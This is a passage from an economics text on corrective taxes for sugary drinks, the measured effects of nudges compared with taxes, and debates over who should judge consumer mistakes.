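Odermatt and Stutzer found that smoking bans raised satisfaction among smokers who had tried to quit and failed. This fits a different account of addiction, in which certain places and situations trigger cravings that higher prices do little to restrain. For these smokers, a ban on smoking in bars may be more useful than a higher price for cigarettes.

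### When some buyers make larger mistakes

Any tax meant to correct a mistake also falls on people who do not make it. In the earlier market, a good costs 6 dollars, and 40 units is the right amount for buyers as a whole. Suppose half the buyers now overvalue each unit by 4 dollars and the other half value it correctly.

| | Right quantity | Units bought without tax | Units bought with $2 tax | Loss without tax | Loss with $2 tax |
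|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate buyers | 20 | 20 | 10 | $0 | $10 |
| Biased buyers | 20 | 40 | 30 | $40 | $10 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 40 | $40 | $20 |

As before, the best uniform tax equals the average bias, here 2 dollars. It cuts the loss from 40 to 20 dollars. Total sales are now right, but the biased buyers still buy 10 units too many and the accurate buyers buy 10 too few.

The average has to give more weight to people who respond more to the price. If each extra dollar of tax made the accurate buyers cut back three times as much as the biased ones, the best tax would be only (1 × 4 + 3 × 0) ÷ 4 = 1 dollar. Economists call this weighted figure the average marginal bias.

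### The best tax on sugary drinks

Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky used this idea in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019) to work out a tax on sugary drinks. They also considered a common objection, that such taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from the poor. American households with incomes below 10,000 dollars buy about twice as much of these drinks per adult as those with incomes above 100,000. Leaving out the tax's effects on how much people work, their formula for the best tax is

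t* = e + γ̄(1 + σ) − Cov(g, s)/D.

- **e** is the externality from one more ounce.
- **γ̄** is the average marginal bias, in cents per ounce.
- **σ** is positive if correcting mistakes mostly benefits poorer people, whose gains the government counts for more.
- **Cov(g, s)** measures regressivity. Here g is the social value of giving a person one more dollar and s is how much that person drinks, so the term is positive when the poor drink more.
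- **D** is how far average consumption falls when the tax rises by one cent per ounce.

If nobody made mistakes and the government had no preference about who gets an extra dollar, the best tax would depend only on e, as in the theory of rational addiction. Regressivity lowers the best tax, but by less when D is large, because people then change their behaviour more for each cent the government collects.

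To estimate the bias, Allcott and his co-authors surveyed households whose grocery purchases a market research company was already tracking. They tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They estimated how much each household would buy if it had the same tastes but knew as much as dietitians and nutritionists and had no self-control problem. The average household would buy about a third less.

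They converted this gap into money by finding the price change that would have the same effect. Suppose a household would buy 28 percent less if it made no mistakes, and a 1 percent price rise makes it buy 1.4 percent less. Its mistakes then have the same effect as a 20 percent discount, or 0.8 cents an ounce on a drink that costs 4 cents an ounce.

The comparison can be misleading if dietitians like soda less than other people do. The researchers controlled for how much people said they enjoyed the drinks and cared about their health, but they could not assign knowledge or self-control at random. People who say they drink too much soda may also be repeating what their doctor has told them.

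They put the average bias at about 0.9 cents an ounce and the cost to others, mainly through health insurance, at about 0.85 cents. After allowing for regressivity, they estimated that the best national tax was between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce. In an overview published the same year, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky note that American cities with such taxes most often charge one cent an ounce, and that the best nationwide rate may be higher.

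### Who bears the tax?

A regressive tax can still help the poor if they make larger mistakes than the rich. Suppose the biased buyers in the table are poor and the accurate ones are rich. The poor pay 60 of the 80 dollars in tax. If the government divides the revenue equally between the groups, the poor get 40 dollars back, so they pay 20 dollars more than they receive. But they gain 30 dollars by buying fewer units that are not worth the cost, so the tax leaves them 10 dollars better off.

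This result depends on the poor buying less when the price rises. If they kept buying 40 units, they would pay 80 dollars in tax and get back 50 dollars, half of the 100 dollars collected, so they would lose 30 dollars and gain nothing. As in the earlier example of a corrective tax, the result also depends on the government returning the revenue.

Gruber and Kőszegi (2004) similarly argued that a cigarette tax that corrects present bias may benefit people with low incomes most, because they smoke more and respond more strongly to prices. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that less educated smokers took less account of the future, and that smokers who took less account of the future responded more to prices in the long run. For sugary drinks, Allcott and his co-authors estimated that mistakes raised consumption by a larger proportion in poor households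 than in rich ones.

### What soft drink taxes have done

A tax on sellers can discourage buyers only if it raises the shelf price. Philadelphia has taxed sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents an ounce since January 2017, and Stephan Seiler, Anna Tuchman and Song Yao found that sellers passed 97 percent of the tax on to buyers. Sales of the taxed drinks fell by 46 percent in the city, but people bought more just outside it, so the overall fall was only 22 percent.

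Cross-border shopping wastes time and fuel, and it leaves the shopper drinking as much as before. Allcott and his co-authors calculated that cross-border shopping could make the best tax for a city as much as 60 percent lower than the best national tax. Shoppers may not behave this way everywhere. In 2024, Scott Kaplan and colleagues reported that prices rose by 33 percent on average in five American cities that tax sugary drinks, including Philadelphia. Purchases there fell by 33 percent, with no clear increase in purchases in neighbouring areas.

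The British levy, which began in April 2018, gave manufacturers a reason to put less sugar in their drinks. They initially paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre on those with 5 to 8 grams, and 24 pence a litre above that. The government had announced the levy two years earlier, and many companies changed their recipes before it started. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that the share of soft drinks above the 5-gram threshold fell from about half in 2015 to 15 percent in February 2019.

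Under a tax per ounce of drink, like Philadelphia's, a company owes the same tax if it halves the sugar. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky therefore recommend taxing the sugar instead of the liquid. Reducing the sugar in drinks also helps people who ignore prices, although those who preferred the old recipe lose some enjoyment, which data on sugar consumption don't measure.

Evidence on health is more limited. Nina Rogers and colleagues estimated in 2023 that obesity among English girls aged 10 and 11 was 8 percent lower than earlier trends implied, but found no such change among boys of that age or younger children. In another study, they estimated that hospital admissions to remove children's decayed teeth were 12 percent lower. Because both studies relied on projections of earlier trends, other changes at the time could explain part of the differences. In the United States, Jessica Jones-Smith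 and colleagues found that children's body mass index fell slightly in Seattle relative to nearby areas after the city introduced its tax, while Emily Gregory and colleagues found little or no effect on children's weight in Philadelphia.

In November 2025 the British government announced that it would lower the sugar threshold to 4.5 grams and extend the levy to sweetened milk drinks from January 2028.

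## How much nudges change behaviour, compared with taxes

A government that does not want to tax sugary drinks can put warning labels on them instead. Labels, reminders and defaults cost little and rarely anger voters, and more than 200 public agencies now use such nudges. Shortly before becoming British prime minister in 2010, David Cameron said the best way to get people to cut their electricity bills was to show them what their neighbours spend. Harford (2026) argues in *Nudge or tax?* that a tax on carbon-intensive energy would be better still. To compare nudges with taxes, economists need to know how much nudges change behaviour, but published studies are an unreliable guide.

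### What published trials find

Studies of nudges measure everything from calories to pension contributions, so researchers convert the results into a common unit, Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between the averages of the nudged group and the control group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If teenagers' sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, a reminder that adds 12 minutes a night has a *d* of 0.2.

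*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts about two-thirds of the nudged group above the control group's average, compared with half if the nudge had no effect.

This average may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with statistically significant results to be published more often than others. Suppose the true effect of a reminder is 0.1, and many researchers test it with 50 people in each group. In trials this small, an estimate has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. If journals publish only the significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least four times the true effect.

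Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias but kept 0.43 as their main estimate of the average effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and put the average at 0.04. It found evidence against any average effect for nudges that provide information or assistance, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections, which gave averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

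The blog Data Colada objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) examined the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the data. The largest, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the staff served them larger portions. The smallest, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section, which the researchers had expected to discourage people from ordering them. The average of the two, 1.42, is not a useful estimate of the effect of either menus or portions. Barbara Rolls, who worked on the pasta study, told Data Colada that the study had not involved a nudge.

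The corrections also depend on the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* points out that 91 percent of the estimates are positive, yet the corrected models imply that nearly half of all nudges backfire. The models place the centre of the curve near zero, so they can account for the high share of positive estimates only if many negative results went unpublished. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot.

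The average of nearly zero is therefore weak evidence that nudges in general do nothing. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan, for example, can more than double participation. But 0.43 is a poor forecast for a new nudge, because the published studies probably exaggerate the typical effect.

### Every trial from two nudge units

Researchers can avoid publication bias if they have the results of every trial, including the failures. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained complete results from two of the largest American nudge units, which design and test nudges for government agencies. Their 2022 article compares these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals.

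| Trials | Average increase in the share of people who acted | Increase relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Two nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

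An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile. Adding a sentence to a letter that an agency already sends to 100,000 people costs almost nothing, and an effect of that size would lead 1,400 more of them to claim a benefit or pay a bill on time. These results also count against the view that nudges have no average effect, because the units could not leave out the trials that failed.

### Nudges and climate change

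*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates, collected by an earlier team, from 91 field studies of attempts to get people to save energy, recycle or reuse hotel towels without paying them to. The average effect was a *d* of 0.093 in the desired direction before correction and zero after it. The model gave a 98.4 percent probability that the true average is exactly zero.

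The correction relied almost entirely on a method that compares large trials with small ones. Suppose large trials with a standard error of 0.02 show an average effect of 0.04, while small trials with a standard error of 0.10 show 0.20. A straight line through the two points gives an effect of zero at a standard error of zero, so the method's estimate is that a perfectly precise trial would show no effect.

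But small trials can have larger effects for other reasons. A researcher with 50 households may visit each one in person, while a company with 50,000 customers sends a letter. When Hardaker and colleagues instead used only selection models, which estimate how many insignificant results went unpublished, the average effect was 0.064, and the data were about as likely under a true average of zero as under a nonzero one.

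Many of the trials were also too small to detect a modest benefit. In the largest studies, with more than 500 observations in each group, the uncorrected average effect was 0.028. A trial needs about 40,100 observations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, and only eight of the 17 estimates from these studies came from samples that large.

### Converting a nudge into a price change

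Even an accurate estimate of the average effect of nudges does not show whether the effect is large enough to matter. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares nudges with price changes in the same markets, using 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of electricity, cigarettes, flu vaccines, household water and alcohol.

Their measure, the equivalent price change, is the price change that would alter behaviour as much as the average nudge does. They calculate it by dividing the nudge's effect by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price changes by 1 percent. The average electricity nudge cuts consumption by 4.75 percent and the elasticity is about 0.45, so the equivalent price change is roughly 4.75 ÷ 0.45, or 10.7 percent using unrounded figures.

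| Market | Effect of the average nudge | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −4.75% | 0.45 | 10.7% increase |
| Cigarettes | about −14% | 0.49 | 28.1% increase |
| Flu vaccines | +34.8% | 0.33 | 104.2% subsidy |
| Water | −6.5% | 0.38 | 17.3% increase |
| Alcohol | −19.1% | 0.57 | 34.2% increase |

The flu result means a typical nudge, such as a text message reminder, raises vaccination slightly more than making the vaccine free does. This comparison is less certain than the others because it rests on only nine estimates of how people respond to the vaccine's price. Calculating the cigarette figure took an extra step because most studies record whether people quit, not how much they smoke. List and colleagues define nudges broadly, including leaflets and other health education but excluding medication, therapy and financial incentives.

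An equivalent price change can be large simply because people hardly respond to prices. A nudge that reduced electricity use by only 1 percent would still have the same effect as a price increase of more than 2 percent. Politicians can use the measure to judge how unpopular a tax with the same effect would be, but it does not show whether the change in behaviour is worthwhile.

To correct for publication bias, List and colleagues compared the number of results that just reached statistical significance with the number that just missed it. Without bias, the two numbers should be similar. But just-significant results were 1.64 times as common as just-insignificant ones in nudge studies, and 1.59 times as common in price studies, so they weighted insignificant results more heavily by those factors. Most of their estimates became much less precise but hardly changed in size. One likely reason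 for the small change is that bias had inflated both the nudge effects and the elasticities, and dividing one by the other cancels much of the error.

### Why the electricity results disagree

Hardaker and colleagues analysed energy use separately and found that the average effect fell from 0.094 to 0.005 after correction, which is almost no effect. List and colleagues found that the average electricity nudge has as much effect as a 10.7 percent price increase, with or without their correction.

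The two teams used different collections of studies. List and colleagues had 35 estimates of the effects of electricity nudges, mostly reports comparing a household with its neighbours, real-time displays of electricity use, and energy-saving tips. Hardaker and colleagues had 47 estimates from a collection published in 2019.

The corrections also differ in strength. List and colleagues applied the same modest adjustment to nudges in all five markets. Hardaker and colleagues estimated the bias separately for energy and averaged over many models, including some in which the average effect is exactly zero. Their energy estimate was still only 0.007 without the comparison of large and small trials, so that comparison alone does not explain the gap.

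Another part of the disagreement may come from the units. Electricity use varies greatly between households. If its standard deviation is 60 percent of the average, a 2 percent saving has a *d* of only 0.03, which is too small to detect in most trials. Yet with an elasticity of 0.45, the price would have to rise by more than 4 percent to produce the same saving.

Very large trials have also found a saving of about 2 percent. In 2011, Hunt Allcott reported that letters comparing households with their neighbours reduced energy use by an average of 2 percent in experiments covering about 600,000 American households. That figure is probably a better guide to the effect of this kind of nudge than either zero or 4.75 percent.

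### Why a tax can do more good in total

List and colleagues found that nudges change behaviour more cheaply than taxes or subsidies in all five markets, but that the cheaper policy often does not do the most good. The table shows their estimates for a country that starts with no taxes, subsidies or nudges. The first two columns give the net benefit per dollar spent on a policy or raised by a tax, and the last two give the total yearly benefit per household, smoker, drinker or other person affected.

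| Market | Tax or subsidy, per dollar | Nudge, per dollar | Best tax or subsidy, total | Nudge, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.66 | $1.03 | $744 | $104 |
| Cigarettes | $0.18 | $18.95 | $69 | $104 |
| Flu vaccines | $1.59 | $61.14 | $61 | $28 |
| Water | $0.13 | $1.33 | $26 | $23 |
| Alcohol | $0.48 | $3.38 | $278 | $196 |

For electricity, the best tax yields about seven times the total benefit of the nudge because it changes behaviour far more. In the researchers' figures, a household uses 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year and pays 13 cents for each. Each kilowatt-hour does 19 cents of damage to other people, and the household overvalues it by about 1.4 cents, so the best tax is roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

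The nudge saves about 520 kilowatt-hours. Each would have cost society about 20 cents more than it was worth to the household, so the total gain is about $104. The tax saves about 7,600 kilowatt-hours. The first one saved also brings a gain of about 20 cents, but the gain shrinks as households give up increasingly valuable uses, and the last one brings almost none. At an average of 10 cents each, the total gain is about $760, close to the $744 that List and colleagues report.

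The exact ratio is doubtful. A 20-cent tax would more than double the price and cut consumption by about 70 percent, which is a long way to extrapolate from an average elasticity. The damage figure also looks high. List and colleagues value a tonne of carbon dioxide at 181 dollars, so 19 cents of damage implies emissions of about a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, which is typical of a coal plant but more than twice the American average. If the damage is 7 cents, the same arithmetic gives about 134 dollars for the tax and 40 for the nudge, a ratio of a little over three. However, the totals exclude the cost of running the nudge, about 54 dollars per household, and including it would widen the gap.

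Cigarettes are the only market in which a nudge has a larger total benefit than a tax, but this result does not apply to the United States today, where the average tax is already $3.01 a pack, almost exactly the $3.00 that List and colleagues calculate to be best. Another nudge would push smoking below the best level and lower welfare by about $6 per smoker a year.

All these figures assume that a nudge exactly corrects people's mistakes. The researchers use this assumption to estimate that households overvalue electricity by 1.4 cents, or 10.7 percent of the price. If a nudge corrects only half of a mistake, the mistake is twice as large as the nudge's effect suggests, which strengthens the case for a tax. When List and colleagues allowed for partial correction, taxes and subsidies produced a larger total benefit than nudges in all five markets.

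### When a label affects the wrong people

A nudge can also move average behaviour in the right direction but still make people worse off. In the earlier market, only half the buyers overvalue the good, by 4 dollars a unit, and total sales are 20 units too high. Suppose the government, instead of taxing the good, adds a warning label that makes some buyers value each unit 2 dollars less.

| Who responds to the label | Total units bought | Total loss |
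|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | $40 |
| Biased buyers only | 50 | $10 |
| Accurate buyers only | 50 | $50 |

Sales fall by 10 units whichever group responds, so the two labels would look equally successful if only sales were measured. But one reduces the loss by 30 dollars, while the other increases it by 10 dollars. The harmful case is plausible for sugary drinks. People who care about their health may read the warnings, while those who drink too much because they don't think about their health may ignore them.

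*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments that tested labels. In the first, 1,267 American car owners chose between leasing a car that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30. The researchers asked participants what each car would be worth to them if gasoline were free, then subtracted the cost of the gasoline each participant would use. They measured each person's mistake as the difference between this value and what the person was willing to pay. Most participants then chose again with one of four fuel economy labels on the screen, while a control group saw none.

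In the second experiment, 2,619 people chose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives, and about a fifth of them received a pack they had chosen. Some saw a nutrition label, a stop sign with a health warning, or a graphic warning. The researchers estimated the participants' biases using a nutrition quiz and a question about self-control, as the earlier research on the best soda tax did.

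| | Less efficient car, per year | Sugary drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average overvaluation | $135 | $2.56 |
| Harm to others | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average effect of labels on what people would pay | −$59 | −$0.43 |
| Standard deviation of that effect | $174 | $0.86 |

The labels worked in the right direction on average, but their effects varied far more than they averaged. The car labels had no clear tendency to affect the people with the largest biases most, and the drink labels affected those people least. To combine these facts, Allcott and colleagues use a formula for the change in welfare, which in the case of no tax is approximately

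½{ρ[(δ̄ + τ̄)² − δ̄²] + 2Cov(δ, τ) + Var(τ)} × D′.

- **δ** is a buyer's bias plus the harm to others, and δ̄ is its average.
- **τ** is the label's effect on what that buyer would pay, and τ̄ is its average.
- **ρ** is the share of a tax that sellers would pass on in the price, about 0.8 in both markets.
- **D′** is the change in demand when the price rises by one dollar. It is negative, so anything that makes the part in braces larger reduces welfare.

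The first term is the average effect, which alone would have raised welfare by $4.36 per car per year. The covariance measures whether the label affects the right people, and the variance measures how much its effect differs from person to person. Together these two terms reduced welfare by $4.43, so the car labels lowered it by 7 cents overall. The drink labels raised welfare slightly, because people overvalued sugary drinks so much that almost any reduction helped.

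With the best possible tax in place, both kinds of label lower welfare. The tax has brought total sales to the right level, so a label's average effect no longer helps, and the variation it adds to people's choices does harm. A city that already taxes soda heavily may therefore gain little from adding a warning.

Participants made simplified choices on a screen and did not lease a car. Allcott and colleagues do not expect their exact figures to hold elsewhere, but the problem they describe also affects the comparison between nudges and taxes. They criticized a 2023 version of List and colleagues' paper for assuming that a nudge offsets the same share of everyone's bias. List and colleagues now accept that their estimates for partly effective nudges are upper bounds, because the estimates leave out the harm from uneven effects.

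The drinks experiment also suggests that the label that reduces demand most may be the wrong one to choose. The graphic warning reduced what people would pay for sugary drinks more than the nutrition label did, but its effect was just over a third as large among people who said they "definitely" drank too much as among everyone else. It was also unpleasant to look at, and participants said they would pay about 1 dollar on average to keep it off a 12-pack, but 2 dollars to have the nutrition label. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) also found that reports comparing households' energy use raised welfare by less than the usual evaluations imply, because those evaluations leave out the costs to the people who receive the reports.

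## Who should judge when a consumer has made a mistake

Every estimate of whether a label or a tax helps people depends on a judgement about what they should have bought. Researchers studying sugary drinks used the purchases of dietitians and nutritionists as the standard. Those studying pensions had to decide how far to trust the choices that the same worker makes under different defaults. If a person's choices do not show what is good for her, economists need another standard. They disagree about what it should be and whether to trust governments to apply it.

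Some mistakes are easy to identify. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes markets in which energy companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest supplier. Since nobody wants to pay more for the same thing, it is reasonable to call this a mistake. The same is true of employees who pick a dominated health plan.

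Other cases are harder to judge. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, published in 1998, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. For any given delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but the inconsistency does not show whether the Mars bar or the apple is the mistake.

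### Libertarian paternalism

Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed "libertarian paternalism" in 2003. They argued that governments and firms should steer people towards better choices but leave them free to choose otherwise. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The standard is the judgement a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

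This standard works best when people already know what they want. *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes such cases from those in which people struggle with self-control and those in which they would be content with more than one outcome. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she would have been equally happy with a more expensive plan with better coverage, she will approve of whichever default she gets. Sunstein suggests that in such cases we may have to measure people's welfare directly or find out what informed people usually pick when they choose for themselves.

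Sugden objects that *Nudge* does not keep to its own standard. When Thaler and Sunstein discuss smoking, drinking and diet, they conclude from the health risks that people's current choices cannot be the best way to promote their well-being. But suppose Jane buys a cream doughnut one afternoon instead of a kiwi fruit. She may agree that a lifetime of doughnuts would be bad for her and still think, on reflection, that she was right to have this one. Health statistics cannot establish that she would call her purchase a mistake, even if they show that she would live longer on a different diet.

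Sugden does accept that a whole population can be wrong in ways researchers can measure. If every drinker thinks "it won't happen to me" and many become alcoholics, their beliefs were too optimistic on average. This suggests that paternalists would have better evidence if they compared people's predictions with what later happened, rather than relying on health risks alone. Researchers could do this, for example, with the high school smokers who wrongly expected to quit.

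### The rational self inside the person

Infante and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that the preferences Thaler and Sunstein want to satisfy may not exist. They argue that behavioural economists reject the rational consumer as a description of behaviour but still assume that each person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On that assumption, removing a person's errors would reveal a consistent set of preferences.

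To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts do not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent item without making a reasoning error, and his choice would not tell the cafeteria manager what Joe "really" prefers.

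The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can conclude that he would be better off with the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regrets also depend on his situation. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money to buy it, he might have regretted that instead. Asking Joe which of these moments reflects his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

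This objection is strong against policies that rely on a judgment about whether Joe wants cake, but weaker against policies that correct factual errors. Norman, who bought a sour apple because he thought it was sweet, can discover his mistake by biting into it, without needing an inner rational agent.

Paternalists can also stop claiming to satisfy hidden preferences. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and defends a different standard for judging whether they choose badly. But a government that adopts such a standard can no longer claim to be only carrying out people's own wishes.

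### Ranking only what people choose consistently

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) doubts that economists can work out what makes people happy from their choices alone. He describes a man who can share a prize equally with a partner or keep it all. The man shares it to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would have the money without the guilt. But his choices cannot reveal this, because he is responsible for the result whenever he chooses.

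Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by a person's choices instead of by any underlying goal. They count one option as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, the two options remain unranked.

Take the earlier example of a woman whose choices between drinks seem to go round in a circle.

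| Drinks on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | Tea |
| Coffee and juice | Coffee |
| Tea and juice | Juice |
| Tea, coffee and juice | Tea |

A consumer never chooses coffee when she could have tea, or juice when she could have coffee, so tea ranks above coffee and coffee ranks above juice. Tea and juice are unranked, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available. A host with all three drinks should serve her tea, because it is the only one with nothing ranked above it. A host with only tea and juice could serve either.

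Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking never contains a cycle, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite menu. Without the last row of the table, each drink would rank below another, so the host would have no best one to serve. They also prove that no other ranking compares more options without sometimes overruling a choice. But respecting every choice includes respecting mistakes. If the woman likes coffee best but overlooks it whenever tea is on the menu, the criterion still ranks tea above coffee.

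The criterion often gives no answer in the cases that matter most for policy. Someone may choose one option in advance and another when the moment comes, as gym members do. Someone else may choose strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but buy nothing when there are 30. In both cases, the criterion leaves the options unranked. If someone would value a mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser, the medians in the mug experiment, the criterion ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, but does not rank it against the sums in between.

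The same uncertainty can make it unclear whether a tax helps or harms. In the earlier market, a good costs 6 dollars and buyers purchase 40 units. Suppose an advertisement makes them willing to pay 2 dollars more for each unit, so they buy 60, and the government responds with a 2-dollar tax that brings them back to 40. The government refunds the 80 dollars they pay in tax, so their only loss or gain comes from the 20 units they give up. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not determine whether to value those units by what buyers would pay after seeing the advertisement or by what they would pay without it. By the first measure, the units were worth 20 dollars more in total than they cost, so the tax does harm. By the second, they were worth 20 dollars less, so the tax does good.

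To judge whether a consumer has made a mistake, an economist has to exclude some of the consumer's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, for instance when a situation confuses or manipulates the chooser, but want economists to state their reasons openly and base them on objective evidence where possible. Excluding purchases caused by a false advertisement is easy to justify, but if the advertisement only showed attractive people enjoying the product, economists would still disagree about who should judge.

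Bernheim and Rangel also extend the first welfare theorem to consumers whose choices are inconsistent. Suppose all choices count, firms maximize profits, and there are no ordinary market failures such as externalities. Then no feasible change from a competitive equilibrium would be better for every consumer by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. The proof resembles the standard one, because nothing a consumer could have afforded ranks above the bundle she chose.

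This result covers almost any pattern of behaviour, but the more people's choices conflict, the fewer options the criterion can rank and the more easily an outcome counts as efficient. If everybody's choices depended completely on presentation, no option would rank above another and every allocation would count as efficient. The theorem also no longer holds in general once economists exclude choices they consider mistaken.

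### Markets as opportunities

Sugden defends markets for the opportunities they offer and gives up on measuring how well people satisfy their preferences. Thaler and Sunstein criticize a Cinnabon bakery at Chicago's O'Hare airport, whose smell tempts travellers heading for fruit and yoghurt. Sugden imagines himself as a tired passenger with a delayed flight who suddenly wants something sweet and finds somebody selling it. He may not have wanted a cinnamon bun an hour earlier and may regret eating it later, but he wants one now, and he can value living in an economy where businesses try to anticipate such wants. He does not mind if the bakery planned the smell, as long as the bakery does not deceive him.

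He supports this view with a theorem that does not involve consistent preferences. In a competitive equilibrium, any group of people can already make every exchange they might want with one another, except those in which somebody loses money compared with trading at market prices. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2. Jane would not give Joe a pear for one apple, because she could get two in the market. Joe would not give her three apples for a pear, because he could buy one for the price of two apples. The only exchange left is two apples for one pear, which each of them can already make in the market.

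Sugden's theorem assumes that people never want an exchange that loses them money in this way. This assumption is weaker than full rationality, but the employees who chose dominated health plans violated it. The theorem also treats each period separately. Someone who buys a mug for 7 dollars on Monday and sells it for 3 on Tuesday, when the price has fallen, got what he wanted on both days, even though he is 4 dollars poorer and has no mug. Sugden accepts this, but many people would want to know whether the buyer was glad he made the two trades.

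Thoma (2020) calls the critique of latent preferences powerful. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach also has limitations. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, defends giving opportunity priority over welfare, saying that he is looking for rules that everyone could agree to.

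### When a bias is a sensible rule of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed mistakes are not mistakes. Like Herbert Simon, he thinks people have to decide with limited time and knowledge. He judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it, not by whether it obeys the axioms of choice theory. He calls this standard ecological rationality.

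One of his favourite examples is dividing savings equally among the available investments, which ignores everything an investor might know about their risks and returns. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of data, and none of them consistently did better. The sophisticated methods have to estimate risks and returns from past data, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the methods' advantages. The researchers calculated that with 25 assets, a standard method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division.

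Gigerenzer also argues that people are often right to respond to how someone presents an option, because the presentation carries information. A doctor who says 90 percent of patients survive an operation may be hinting that she recommends it. The employees who seem to have taken their company's default investment as advice fit this account.

But a rule that works well in one environment can work badly in another. Assuming that the listed price is close to the final price saves time, but it misleads consumers when a ticket website adds its fees at checkout. Gigerenzer's argument is weakest where a seller has designed the environment to profit from the rule. Even then, he would rather teach people to recognize the problem than steer them around it. Teaching leaves the judgement with the consumer, but it helps only the people it reaches, and those who would have gained most from software for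 comparing drug plans were the least likely to try it.

### Would governments make better decisions?

Even if consumers make mistakes, officials may make worse ones. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, argues that people make fewer errors when they have more to lose from them. A consumer suffers the consequences of her own bad decisions, while an official who decides for her does not.

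Suppose there is a one-half chance that a product has a hidden harm that would leave a buyer 200 dollars worse off. Knowing the truth is worth 100 dollars to her, so each percentage point added to her chance of finding out is worth 1 dollar. If the first point costs 2 cents and each further point costs 2 cents more than the last, she will stop at a 50 percent chance, because the next point would cost more than 1 dollar. An official who faces the same costs but cares a fifth as much about her welfare values each point at 20 cents, and so will stop at 10 percent.

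The result changes if the official decides for many people at once. With ten buyers, each percentage point of certainty is worth 2 dollars to the official, who will keep investigating until sure of the truth. Glaeser acknowledges this advantage but sees it as a reason for governments to provide information rather than restrict choice.

Glaeser argues that a company may find it cheaper to persuade a few officials than millions of customers. Pfizer spent $2.96 billion on advertising in one year, while the entire American health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000. These figures don't measure how much it costs to change a mind. Glaeser also notes that dividing power between courts, legislators and the executive makes persuasion more expensive.

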